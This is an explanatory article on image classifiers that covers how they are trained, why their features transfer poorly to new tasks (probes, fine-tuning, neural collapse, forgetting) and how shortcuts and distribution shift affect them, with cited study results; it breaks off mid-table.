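# Why image classifiers are hard to reuse and easy to fool, and what that shows about general learning

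## What an image classifier learns and what makes it narrow

An image classifier is a trained function that takes the pixels of an image and gives a score to each label in a fixed list. Phone galleries use classifiers to sort pictures by subject, and researchers have trained them to flag pneumonia on chest X-rays. Since about 2012, nearly all image classifiers have been neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. A training program adjusts the constants in that arithmetic, called weights, on labelled examples until the right label tends to get the highest score.

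Image classifiers match or beat people on the best-known benchmarks, at least by some measures, but they have two well-documented limits. A classifier trained for one visual task cannot perform a different one, and an imperceptible change to an image can turn a correct classification into a wrong one. Researchers disagree about what these limits show about learning in general, partly because "generalise" can refer to several different abilities.

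### From pixels to label scores

A program receives an 800-by-600-pixel colour photograph of a cat as 1.44 million numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, each a whole number from 0 to 255. If the camera moves slightly, all of those numbers can change while the right label stays "cat". The Stanford CS231n lecture *Image Classification* (2025) uses the term "semantic gap" for this difference between the numbers and the label.

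The simplest classifier, called a linear classifier, computes a score for each label by multiplying every pixel value by a weight, summing the products and adding a constant. In the lecture's toy example, the image has four pixels, with values 56, 231, 24 and 2. The cat weights are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0, and the constant is 1.1, so the cat score is −96.8. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so a classifier with ten labels needs 30,720 weights and ten constants. Linear classifiers are weak because each label has only one set of weights, which has to fit both cats facing left and cats facing right.

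Neural networks overcome this by stacking layers. A typical early layer applies the same small grid of weights, often 3 by 3, to every patch of the image and records a weighted sum for each patch. Then it sets the negative sums to zero. Without a step like this, the stack would be equivalent to a single linear classifier. The next layer does the same to the first layer's outputs, and so on, so numbers deeper in the network depend on larger regions of the photograph.

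ResNet-50, a 50-layer network from 2015 that many experiments still use, usually takes images of 224 by 224 pixels. The cat photograph, shrunk to that size, enters as 150,528 numbers, and the layers before the last one reduce it to 2,048. These 2,048 numbers are the network's features, which the last layer turns into label scores. Training does not require a feature to correspond to anything a person would name, such as fur or a pointed ear.

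The last layer is again a linear classifier, but its inputs are features instead of pixels. It has 2,048 weights for each label, so the list of possible answers is built into the network.

### The loss and its gradient

Raw scores can be any size, positive or negative. A function called softmax converts them to probabilities. It raises the number *e* to the power of each score, which makes every result positive, then divides each result by the sum of all the results. Suppose the cat photograph gets a score of 3.2 for "cat" and scores of 5.1 and −1.7 for two wrong labels, as in a worked example from Stanford CS231n. The table shows the softmax calculation for these scores, and its last column gives the gradient, explained below.

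| Label | Score | *e* to the power of the score | Probability | Change in loss per unit of score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cat (correct) | 3.2 | 24.5 | 0.13 | −0.87 |
| First wrong label | 5.1 | 164.0 | 0.87 | +0.87 |
| Second wrong label | −1.7 | 0.18 | 0.00 | +0.00 |

This classifier assigns probabilities only to its three listed labels, and those probabilities add up to 1 even when the photograph shows something else, such as a teapot.

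Training needs a single number for how wrong an answer is, usually the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability on the correct label. Here that is −log(0.13), or 2.04. A probability of 1 on "cat" would give a loss of zero, and the loss grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Equal probabilities for the three labels would give a loss of 1.10, so this classifier is doing worse than an even guess. An untrained network with ten labels starts at about 2.3, the logarithm of 10. The loss depends only on the probability of the correct label, so two networks that both put 0.9 on "cat" have the same loss, even if one computed it from the animal and the other from the sofa underneath it.

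The gradient lists, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly and everything else stayed fixed. The calculation starts at the scores. The entry for each score, shown in the last column of the table, is the label's probability, with 1 subtracted if that label is correct. Raising the cat score by 0.1 would lower the loss by a little under 0.09.

From there, the training program works backwards through the network, using the chain rule to calculate the rest of the gradient. The entry for a weight in the last layer is the entry for its score times the feature that the weight multiplies, and the program calculates the entries for earlier layers in the same way. It then subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights. The program repeats this training step many thousands of times, on small batches of images.

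The backward calculation can continue past the first layer's weights to the input, where it produces a second list showing how much a change in each pixel value would change the loss. *Shape Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (Borji, 2020) includes pseudocode that uses both lists in the same loop. One line shifts each pixel value by a small fixed amount in whichever direction raises the loss, and a later line shifts the weights in the direction that lowers it. Ordinary training changes only the weights, while an attacker changes only the image.

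### ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and what a test score measures

Two collections of labelled images recur in this research. One is ImageNet, which holds some 14 million photographs, though the name usually refers to the subset used in an annual contest that began in 2010. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) report in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* that from 2012 on this subset had 1,000 labels, 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The organisers gathered candidates from image search engines and paid online workers to confirm that each picture matched its label. A check of 1,500 test images found five errors. Some labels, including those for 120 breeds of dog, are much more specific than the words people use in everyday speech.

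CIFAR-10 is far smaller, with ten labels (airplane, car, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck), 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with three color values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers. Much of the work on fooling classifiers uses CIFAR-10 because training on it is quick. The reference model in *VanillaBench* (2026) gets 99.44% of the test images right, so there is little room left to improve ordinary accuracy on it.

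A test score is the share of held-out images that a classifier labels correctly. Researchers use it to estimate how well the classifier would do on new images from the same source. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) describe this source as a distribution D, which produces labelled images with certain frequencies. Nobody can compute the probability that the classifier is wrong on a new image from D, so researchers estimate it by counting errors on a sample from D. If the sample has 10,000 images, random error moves the result by at most about one percentage point, at 95% confidence.

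That estimate is reliable only if the training images, the test images and the images a classifier will meet later all come from the same D. The standard way to make training and test images come from the same distribution is to shuffle one pool of images and split it at random. ImageNet comes close to this. Its validation and test images are a random split of one pool, but its training images were collected earlier by the same procedure. When Recht and colleagues followed that procedure again to build a new test set, the model with the best original score dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. They attribute the drop to the new images being slightly harder, so even carefully repeating the procedure did not reproduce D exactly.

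A good score also doesn't show which rule the classifier has learned. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons in pictures where stars always sat at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network could separate the two by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, because the moons were smaller. All three rules work on test images with the same layout. The network had learned to use location, and its accuracy fell to chance once the objects could appear anywhere.

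### Four meanings of "it generalises"

Someone who says that a classifier generalises may mean that it correctly labels new images of the same kind, that it still performs the same task when conditions such as location or weather change, that what it learned helps with a new task, or that it withstands inputs an opponent has chosen to mislead it. A test score measures only the first of these abilities, and a dog-breed classifier shows how little we can infer from that score about the others.

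In *Spawrious*, Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) used an image generator to make about 152,000 pictures of four dog breeds in six settings. They then took networks already trained on ImageNet and trained them further to name the breed. In one version of the task, each breed had its own background, which appeared in 97% of its pictures in one training set and 87% in another. The remaining pictures of every breed showed a beach. In the test, each breed appeared against a background that had belonged to another breed in training.

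| Breed | Usual background in training | Background in the test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bulldog | Jungle | Mountain |
| Dachshund | Mountain | Snow |
| Labrador | Snow | Desert |
| Corgi | Desert | Jungle |

Every method that Lynch and colleagues tried scored 98 to 99% on new pictures with the training backgrounds. An ordinarily trained ResNet-50 scored 71% on the swapped backgrounds, and its scores ranged from 53% to 84% across all six versions of the task. The errors are consistent with it relying on the background to identify the dog. For example, it classified bulldogs on mountains as dachshunds.

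A rule that used only the background, and guessed at random on beaches, would score about 98% on pictures like the first training set, about 90% on pictures like the second, and zero after the swap. The network scored 71% after the swap, so it had learned a good deal about dogs. But it also relied on the scenery enough to get more than a quarter of the swapped pictures wrong, and its near-perfect test score did not reveal this.

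The pictures are synthetic and the link between breed and background is much tighter than in any ordinary photo collection, so these figures do not estimate how often a real dog-breed app fails. The size of the drop also depends heavily on the underlying network. *Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Vision Models* (2025) used a similar swap, and a classifier built on the pretrained network DINO-v2 scored 81%, while one built on MoCo-v3 scored 37%.

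The breed classifier cannot label a dog as sitting or running, because it has only four outputs, one for each breed. The dog's posture is often clear in the image, since the prompts behind the *Spawrious* pictures varied it. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Kornblith, Shlens and Le, 2018) tested ImageNet networks on 12 other datasets, with 10 to 500 labels each, and every dataset required further training on its own labelled images. This training can be a linear probe, which is a new last layer trained on unchanged features, or fine-tuning, which adjusts all or most of the weights. High breed accuracy does not show that the classifier's features would help in judging posture, because a network could identify breeds almost perfectly using features that contain no information about posture.

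An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed, within a stated limit, so that a model answers wrongly while the right answer for a person stays the same. The evidence on such inputs comes from a different dog-breed classifier. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a large pretrained network on several datasets, including Stanford Dogs, and attacked it at intervals during the process. The attack could change each pixel value by at most 1/255 of the brightness range, the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. On the dog photographs, resistance to the attack rose, then fell sharply while ordinary accuracy gained its last ten points or so. On Caltech-256, a set of everyday objects, ordinary accuracy settled near 90%, while accuracy under attack fell from a peak of about 25% to about 10%. Attacks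 with a larger limit do more damage. With a limit of 8/255, Borji reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 88.7% to 1.8%. A stronger attack could reduce any of these accuracies under attack further.

Li and colleagues also tested changed conditions by fine-tuning models on one style of picture, such as clip art, and testing them on others. Accuracy on the unfamiliar styles rose along with ordinary accuracy and then levelled off, without the kind of collapse seen under attack. The datasets differ, so only the trends are comparable, but they suggest that coping with changed conditions and resisting attacks are also separate abilities.

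The vocabulary for the wider question comes largely from *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), in which the AI researcher François Chollet ranked systems by how far they can go beyond what they have already met. His example of "local generalization", the lowest level above none, is a classifier that can tell unseen cats from unseen dogs after training on many labelled pictures of both. He also separated skill at a task from the process of acquiring skills. A person who plays chess well must have learned to, and could presumably have learned other things the same way, whereas a chess program's skill may come entirely from the people who built it. Formal accounts of general intelligence, which *Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds* (2026) briefly reviews, add up performance over a range of tasks, but two plain definitions are enough for most purposes. Narrow competence is high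 performance on one specified task, whatever else the system can do. General learning, which the same system can also have, is the ability to become competent at new and varied tasks from little further experience.

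## Why a trained classifier is hard to reuse for another task

Suppose someone has a classifier for four breeds of dog and now wants to know whether a dog is sitting or running. The classifier can't do this as it stands. A linear probe works well with some networks and badly with others, even when the networks are equally good at their original task. Fine-tuning usually works, but it needs new labelled images and tends to ruin the classifier's performance on its original task.

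### Three ways to reuse a classifier

Unless it is modified, the breed classifier can only output one of its four breeds, no matter how much the network has learned about posture during training.

The only exception is a new task whose answers are already among the classifier's labels. Oxford-IIIT Pets contains photographs of 37 cat and dog breeds, 25 of which match ImageNet labels. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, took an ImageNet classifier's top answer for each photograph, translated it into a Pets breed, and got 71.2% right without any training on Pets. The same method did much worse on their other datasets.

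To build a linear probe, the user keeps the network's features fixed and trains only a new last layer. With ResNet-50's 2,048 features and two postures, this layer has 4,096 weights and two constants, compared with roughly 25 million weights in the whole network, so it is quick to train. But a probe can only form weighted sums of the features, so if no such sum distinguishes sitting dogs from running ones, more training will not help.

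Fine-tuning also starts with a new last layer, but it then adjusts the earlier layers too, starting from their old weights, so the features can change to suit the new task. A probe's accuracy therefore indicates what the features already contain, while accuracy after fine-tuning indicates how good a starting point the old weights are. A network can do badly on one measure and well on the other.

### Which layers belong to the old task

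The first layer of almost any network trained on photographs learns to detect edges at various angles and blobs of colour. The last layer has one output per label, so it is specific to its task. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) tested the layers in between in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* They split the 1,000 ImageNet labels at random into two halves, A and B, with about 645,000 images each, and trained an eight-layer network on each half. Then they copied the first few layers of the A network into a new network, froze them, and trained the remaining layers on B from random weights. If the copied layers suited B as well as they suited A, the new network would match one trained only on B, which classified 62.5% of its images correctly.

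Reusing part of a network can lower accuracy even when the task stays the same. In a control experiment, Yosinski and colleagues copied layers from the B network and retrained the rest on B. Accuracy dropped when the copied layers ended in the middle of the network, most of all after layers 4 and 5. They suggest that neighbouring layers had adjusted to each other during the original training, and that retraining only the upper layers could not restore the match.

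The control let them separate the two effects. Layers 1 and 2 worked almost perfectly on the other half of ImageNet. The accuracy lost at layers 3 to 5 came mostly from splitting up layers that had adjusted to each other, and at layers 6 and 7 mostly from features too specific to the old labels. With seven layers frozen, accuracy fell by about 8 percentage points. When A contained only man-made things and B only natural ones, the drop was about 25 points. Even features from such a distant task were far better than random ones. With three or more layers of random weights, accuracy fell to near chance. When Yosinski and colleagues fine-tuned the copied layers instead of freezing them, the losses disappeared.

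This network is shallow and weak by current standards, and its layer numbers will not match those of a deeper network. The general pattern of widely useful early layers and task-specific late ones has held up better.

### What ImageNet accuracy predicts

In 2018, Kornblith and colleagues tested whether networks that do better on ImageNet also do better at task transfer, which means using what a network learned on one task to do another. They compared 16 networks, with ImageNet accuracies from 71.6% to 80.8%, on 12 datasets that included food, birds, cars, aircraft, textures and scenes. The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and average performance on the new datasets was 0.99 for linear probes and 0.96 for fine-tuning, but only 0.55 for networks trained on the new datasets from scratch.

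Kornblith and colleagues found the correlation of 0.99 in networks they had retrained themselves, with the same settings for each. But when they repeated the probe test on networks published by other groups, the correlation was low and not statistically significant. They traced the difference to four choices in the training procedure. These choices changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one percentage point, but they affected the average accuracy of the probes about as much as replacing the best of the 16 networks with the worst.

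Fine-tuning beat training from scratch in 189 of the 192 combinations of network and dataset, and it beat the linear probe in 179. Its margin over training from scratch was sometimes tiny. On Stanford Cars, which has 196 labels, each for a particular make, model and year, the best network reached 92.7% accuracy from scratch and 93.3% with fine-tuning. On a set of 100 aircraft types, the same network reached 88.8% from scratch and 89.0% with fine-tuning.

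ImageNet sorts cars into only ten broad kinds, such as "sports car", and a network can get those right without learning what distinguishes one model year from the next. The problem is not a shortage of car pictures, since ImageNet's training set has 12,455 of them, more than the 8,144 in the training set of Stanford Cars.

Starting from ImageNet weights saved a lot of time. On average across the datasets, fine-tuning came close to its best accuracy after 26 passes through the training images, while training from scratch took 444, or 17 times as many. The gain in accuracy was largest when labelled images were scarce, and on some datasets it shrank quickly as images were added. On the aircraft dataset, training from scratch caught up at 1,600 images, or 16 per aircraft type. With only 47 to 800 images in total, a linear probe did as well as fine-tuning or better.

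### Equal on ImageNet, far apart on cars

In the 2020 study, Kornblith and colleagues followed up the puzzle about training choices. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with nine losses, eight networks for each, and tested the networks on eight other datasets with both linear probes and fine-tuning. The baseline was the usual cross-entropy loss on softmax probabilities. The table shows this baseline and four of the alternatives. Label smoothing sets the target for the correct label slightly below a probability of 1. A logit penalty adds a cost for large scores. Cosine softmax computes each score from the angle between the features and the label's weights, ignoring their lengths. Squared error doesn't use probabilities, and pushes the correct label's score towards a fixed number and all other scores towards zero.

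| Loss used on ImageNet | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Class separation | Probe on Cars (%) | Probe on Food (%) | Probe on Pets (%) | Fine-tuned on Cars (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax cross-entropy | 77.0 | 0.349 | 60.3 | 74.6 | 92.0 | 91.3 |
| Label smoothing | 77.6 | 0.420 | 54.8 | 72.7 | 92.9 | 91.2 |
| Logit penalty | 77.7 | 0.601 | 48.3 | 68.1 | 92.3 | 91.2 |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9 | 0.641 | 36.7 | 62.0 | 91.1 | 91.3 |
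| Squared error | 77.2 | 0.845 | 15.3 | 39.8 | 84.7 | 91.4 |

Networks trained with softmax and squared error score almost the same on ImageNet (77.0% and 77.2%), but a linear probe on Stanford Cars gets 60.3% with the softmax features and only 15.3% with the squared-error features. Guessing would give about 0.5%, so the squared-error features contain some information about cars, but little that a linear probe can use. After fine-tuning, the softmax network gets 91.3% and the squared-error network 91.4%.

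To find out why, Kornblith and colleagues compared what the networks compute at each depth. Networks trained with different losses were very similar for about the first two-thirds of their layers and diverged only after that. The choice of loss therefore mostly affects layers that fine-tuning changes substantially anyway. This agrees with what Yosinski and colleagues saw in layers 6 and 7 of their eight-layer network. Some differences remained after fine-tuning, though. On SUN397, a collection of scenes in 397 categories, the cosine softmax networks scored 56.9%, compared with 63.4% for the softmax networks.

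### Class separation and neural collapse

The third column of the table, class separation, is the explanation that Kornblith and colleagues propose. The features of an image form a vector, and the cosine distance between two images is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors. Class separation is then

*R*² = 1 − (average distance between images with the same label) ÷ (average distance between all images).

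Separation is 0 if images that share a label are no closer together than images in general, and 1 if the representations of all images with the same label point in exactly the same direction. Across the loss functions, probes tended to do worse when separation was greater (rank correlation −0.93).

The losses also differ in other ways, so that correlation alone is weak evidence. A second experiment is more convincing because it varied only the temperature in cosine softmax, a number that divides the scores before the softmax step. When Kornblith and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.01 to 0.05, ImageNet accuracy rose from 74.9% to 77.6% and class separation from 0.236 to 0.634, but the accuracy of the Cars probe fell from 62.9% to 38.6%. At 0.08, separation reached 0.770 and the probe's accuracy fell to 25.7%, while ImageNet accuracy was still 77.6%, so the features had become worse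 for cars with no benefit to the original task.

The limiting case of high separation is known as neural collapse. Cross-entropy loss can keep falling after a network has every training image right, because the probability of the correct label can still move closer to 1. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied this late phase in three types of network on seven datasets. They found that four things happen together:

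1. The features of all training images with the same label converge on their average, the class mean.
2. The class means, measured from their common centre, become equally long and spread out as widely as possible. With *C* labels, the cosine of the angle between any two of them approaches −1/(*C* − 1). Three means, for example, form an equilateral triangle.
3. The last layer's weights for each label line up with that label's mean.
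4. The classifier's answer becomes whichever label has the nearest mean.

If collapse were complete, the features of a training image would encode only its label. Training images of a sitting corgi and a running corgi would produce the same 2,048 numbers, so no probe could tell them apart.

Real networks stop short of this, but even partial collapse can make their features hard to reuse. Suppose a network was trained on broad labels such as "dog" and "cat", and a new task requires telling two breeds of dog apart. Suppose also that the two breeds' means lie 2 units apart in feature space, and that along the line between them individual dogs scatter around their breed's mean in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. The best boundary for a probe is halfway, 1 unit or two standard deviations from each mean, so 97.7% of dogs fall on the correct side. If training on the label "dog" had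 instead pulled the means to 0.1 units apart and left the scatter unchanged, the boundary would be 0.05 units, or a tenth of a standard deviation, from each mean. The probe would then be right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The shrinking alone is harmless. If the scatter had also shrunk 20-fold, to 0.025, the boundary would again be two standard deviations from each mean, and the probe would again reach 97.7% accuracy, with weights 20 times as large. *Quantifying the Variability Collapse of Neural Networks* (Xu and Liu, 2023) gives the general rule that no invertible linear transformation of the features changes the lowest loss a linear probe can reach, provided that the probe's training does not penalise large weights. Collapse hurts performance on a new task only if it shrinks the differences that the task depends on by more than it shrinks the scatter around them.

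There is some evidence of how that could happen. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, found that features collapse on the training images but not on test images from the same source, so the features of a new photograph still lie some distance from their class mean. Xu and Liu tracked a ResNet-50 during its ImageNet training and found that the scatter within each label shrank along the directions that separate the class means but grew along all the others. Neither result directly shows that the differences between, say, car models shrink faster than the scatter does, but the poor performance of probes on Stanford Cars suggests that something like this happens.

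### Does collapse hurt task transfer or help it?

Papyan and colleagues presented collapse as a benefit because accuracy on test images kept improving as it progressed. Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, argued that collapse is also why a probe can learn new labels from a handful of examples. They measure collapse by dividing the average variance of two groups of features by the squared distance between the groups' means. In the example of the two breeds, this ratio starts at 0.25/4, or 0.0625. It rises to 25 once the means have drawn together and returns to 0.0625 if the scatter shrinks as well, so a lower ratio means that a probe can separate the breeds more easily.

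The theory has two steps. First, if the ratio is small for the training images of two labels, it will probably be small for new images of those labels too, given enough training images. Second, the ratio should also be small for new labels if the network was trained on many labels and the new ones come from the same distribution.

Other experiments found the opposite. Hui and colleagues found several settings in which more collapse on the training set went with worse features for a new task and worse accuracy on the original one. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, added a term to the loss that kept the main part of the network from collapsing. Before the last layer, they inserted extra layers with fixed weights that encouraged collapse. They then trained probes on both parts for eight other datasets.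 In a network called VGG17, the probes' average error was 41.9% on the less collapsed features and 66.4% on the more collapsed ones. Two other types of network showed the same pattern with smaller gaps. The more collapsed features also come from deeper in the network, so collapse is not the only difference. But an ordinary VGG17, without either addition, had an error of 49.5%, which suggests that preventing collapse accounts for part of the gain.

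The collapse that makes features hard to reuse also helped the network notice images that fit none of its labels, such as a teapot shown to a classifier of animals. When Harun and colleagues set the network to accept 95% of familiar images, it wrongly accepted 65% of unfamiliar ones using the more collapsed features and 88% using the less collapsed ones. Detection was poor in both cases, but much better with the more collapsed features.

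Much of the disagreement comes from whether the groups are defined by the old task's labels or the new task's. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Transfer Learning of Deep Models via Neural Collapse*, grouped the new task's images by their new labels. The tighter these groups were, the more accurate the linear probes, both across networks and across the layers of a single network. That is not very surprising, because tight, well-separated groups are more or less what a linear probe needs. When they grouped the original training images by their old labels, the relation was messier. Looser groups helped only up to a point, since random features are also loose but are useless. *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) refines the idea for networks trained without labels, and argues that their features need to collapse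 only along the directions that separate the new task's classes.

The condition in the theory of Galanti and colleagues also helps to explain why both sides have experiments in their favour. Pets consists mostly of breeds that were already ImageNet labels, and there a little extra class separation did no harm or even helped. The probe scored 92.9% with label smoothing and 92.0% with plain softmax. When Kornblith and colleagues retrained only the last layer on ImageNet's own 1,000 labels, using 40,000 images, the features with greater separation also did better. They interpret such features as overfitted to the set of labels rather than to the individual training images. Stanford Cars, by contrast, requires dividing old labels into finer ones, which is harder after collapse because collapse removes the variation within each old label.

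### What fine-tuning does to the old task

Fine-tuning changes the features that don't suit the new task, which makes the network worse at the old one. A network fine-tuned to recognise posture may no longer recognise breeds, even if the user puts the old last layer back. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

Fine-tuning can make a classifier worse at its old task because the loss depends only on the new images and their labels, so its gradient contains no information about the old task. Training therefore adjusts the weights to lower the new loss, even if the old answers get worse. Suppose a model has a single weight *w*, with a loss of (*w* − 1)² on the old task and (*w* − 3)² on the new one. Training on the old task sets *w* to 1. Fine-tuning then moves it to 3, so the new loss falls from 4 to 0 and the old loss rises from 0 to 4. Training on both tasks at once would have set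 *w* to 2, with a loss of 1 on each. A real network has millions of weights, and many of their possible settings may work well for both tasks, but the fine-tuning loss doesn't distinguish these from settings that work only for the new task.

Even a moderate change in the features can make the old last layer give wrong scores, because its weights fit the old features. If a feature that used to be high for corgis is now high for running dogs, the corgi score goes up for every running dog.

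The simplest precaution is to keep a copy of the original weights. This works, but it produces two narrow classifiers instead of one broader one, and the storage adds up over many tasks. Li and colleagues reduced the number of weights that change by at least 90% by fine-tuning one well-chosen layer and connecting it directly to the end of the network, so each new task requires only a small set of extra weights. Users who still have the old training images can also mix them with the new ones. A linear probe avoids the problem entirely because it leaves the features unchanged.

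A network can forget the answers to its old task and still keep something useful from that training. In the experiment with the two halves of ImageNet, Yosinski and colleagues found that networks trained on A and then fine-tuned on B for 450,000 steps beat networks trained only on B by 1.6 points on average. Extra training time explains little of this, because networks trained on B twice were only about 0.2 points better than those trained on it once.

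### Medical images

Reuse matters a great deal in medicine, where labelled scans are scarce and expensive. Isztl, Spitznagel and colleagues (2025), in *When Do Domain-Specific Foundation Models Justify Their Cost?*, compared 12 or 13 set-ups on each of four tasks of recognising or grading eye disease. Depending on the task, networks that started from existing weights scored on average 5.2 to 18.4 points higher than networks trained from scratch. These averages are rough because the two groups contained different networks. The gain varies even more between individual types of network. On diabetic macular edema, with 2,264 images, the compact network SwinV2-tiny reached 99.2% when it started from ImageNet weights and 79.0% from scratch, while ConvNeXtV2-tiny, also compact, gained only 4.2 points. Each figure is based on the best validation score in 100 passes through the data, which makes all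 the scores a little too high.

ImageNet has no retinal scans, so these gains are good evidence that features learned from everyday photographs are useful well outside their original subject. Isztl and colleagues also tried RETFound, a model trained on retinal images and about ten times larger. It came first on only one of the four tasks, grading diabetic retinopathy, with 71.2%. Compact networks trained on ImageNet did better on the other three.

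How a network was first trained can matter as much as the pictures it was trained on. *Understanding the Transfer Limits of Vision Foundation Models* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two models trained on prostate MRI scans. ProFound had learned to fill in hidden parts of a scan, while ProViCNet had learned to tell patches of a scan apart, with help from lesions confirmed by biopsy. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned both models for five tasks and measured how much their features changed, on a scale where 0 means no change. ProViCNet's features shifted by 0.005 for outlining lesions, which resembles its original training, and by 0.78 for correcting image distortions. ProFound showed the opposite pattern, with shifts of 0.006 for correcting distortions and 0.80 for grading how suspicious a scan looks.

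The gains from earlier training followed the same pattern and were smallest on the grading task. ProFound scored 0.634 with that training and 0.620 without it, a difference of at most two of the 148 test patients. Fine-tuning also saved the least computer time on this task, taking 72% as long as training from scratch, compared with 31% for distortion correction.

This evidence is suggestive but limited, with only five tasks per model. Nobody can measure the shift until fine-tuning is over, so a hospital can't use it to choose a model in advance. Huang and colleagues also write that they kept ProFound's main network frozen, in which case its features could not have shifted. The figures for ProViCNet are more reliable because they did retrain its last layers.

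*Representation Transfer of Foundation Models for Ultra-Widefield Retinal Imaging* (Gong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion with a more controlled comparison. It compares frozen networks of the same size that had trained on the same ImageNet pictures in different ways. The only parts trained on the eye scans were a small module that weighs 25 patches from each scan and a linear classifier. Networks that had learned to name objects, or to give consistent outputs for different views of one picture, did better than a network that had learned to reconstruct missing patches. Partial fine-tuning closed much of the gap, just as the large differences between the ImageNet losses with frozen features became much smaller after fine-tuning.

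### How far "cannot be repurposed" is true

A trained classifier whose weights and list of labels are left unchanged can't be reused for a new task unless that task shares labels with the old one. This follows from how the last layer works, so no experiment is needed to show it.

The claim that a trained classifier is hard to reuse is mostly false if it refers to what the network has learned. In the 2018 study by Kornblith and colleagues, fine-tuning beat training from scratch in 189 of 192 cases. In the weak cases, such as Stanford Cars, the old weights added little to the final accuracy, but they shortened training and did not prevent the network from learning the new task. Claims about frozen features have to name the network and the task, since two networks that are equally good on ImageNet can differ widely on another task. A probe on cars can score 60% with one and 15% with the other.

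For each of those 189 successes, people had to choose new labels, attach them to images and run the training again. The 12 datasets had between 2,040 and 75,750 labelled training images each. A user with no pictures labelled "sitting" and "running" cannot use any of these methods to turn a breed classifier into a posture classifier. This limit does not apply to general-purpose vision models, which take the task from a prompt.

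Nearly all of these experiments start from networks trained on at least a hundred labels, usually ImageNet's 1,000, or on large collections of scans. The theory from Galanti and colleagues also applies only when the original training used many labels. A network trained only to separate four breeds of dog is probably a worse starting point, and the 189 out of 192 should not count as evidence about it. The defensible claim is that a classifier with a fixed list of labels cannot do a new task without new labels and further training.

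## How the same task fails under changed conditions

A classifier can also fail at its original task when the images change. A model trained to detect pneumonia at one hospital may do worse at another because the X-ray machines and the patients are different. A difference between the images a model was trained on and the images it is used on is called a distribution shift.

Unlike a new task, a distribution shift keeps the same question and labels, so the classifier can still answer correctly. A shift also differs from an attack, in which someone looks for the change that most harms a particular classifier. A hospital that buys a new X-ray machine causes a shift, because it doesn't choose the new images to mislead the model.

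The harm a shift does depends on which cues the classifier uses. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) divides an image into two parts. For a given label, one part follows the same distribution in training and in use, and the other does not. In the *Spawrious* pictures, the dog belongs to the stable part and the scenery to the changing one. The scenery is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not what people mean by the label. Location was a shortcut for the network that Geirhos and colleagues trained on stars and moons. They point to similar problems in comparative psychology and education, and suggest that shortcut learning may be common to biological and artificial learners.

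### Why training rewards shortcuts

Any cue that raises the probability of the correct label lowers the loss, even if the cue is a shortcut. A shortcut can lower the loss a lot, as the chest X-rays in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) illustrate. At Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 34.2% of the X-rays were labeled "pneumonia", compared with only 1.2% at the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).

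Suppose a network can tell which hospital an X-ray came from but can't detect anything in the lungs. If it ignores the hospital and gives every X-ray a 10.3% probability of pneumonia, the average for the pooled collection, its average cross-entropy loss is 0.33. If it instead gives Mount Sinai's X-rays a probability of 34.2% and NIH's 1.2%, the loss falls by a third, to 0.22, even though the network still can't detect pneumonia.

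### X-rays that give away the hospital

Zech and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet network on X-rays from both hospitals. They tested it on new patients from the same hospitals and on 3,807 X-rays from a third hospital system, in Indiana. They measured the AUC, which is the chance that a random X-ray with pneumonia gets a higher score than a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The network's AUC was 0.931 on the first two hospitals combined and 0.815 in Indiana.

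The network's score of 0.931 on the pooled X-rays overstated how well it read lungs, so its lower score in Indiana doesn't show that it read them less well there. It scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai's patients alone and 0.733 on NIH's alone. Ranking the pooled X-rays by hospital, without looking at them, gives 0.861, so much of the 0.931 came from telling the hospitals apart.

Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for over 99.9% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right, but the network could also identify the hospital without it. When they divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

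*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out that a network may contain information about the hospital without using it to diagnose pneumonia. To test whether the network uses it, one has to change the cue and see whether the answers change. Zech and colleagues did something close to this with five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every group, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals varied.

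| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai (%) | Pneumonia at NIH (%) | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
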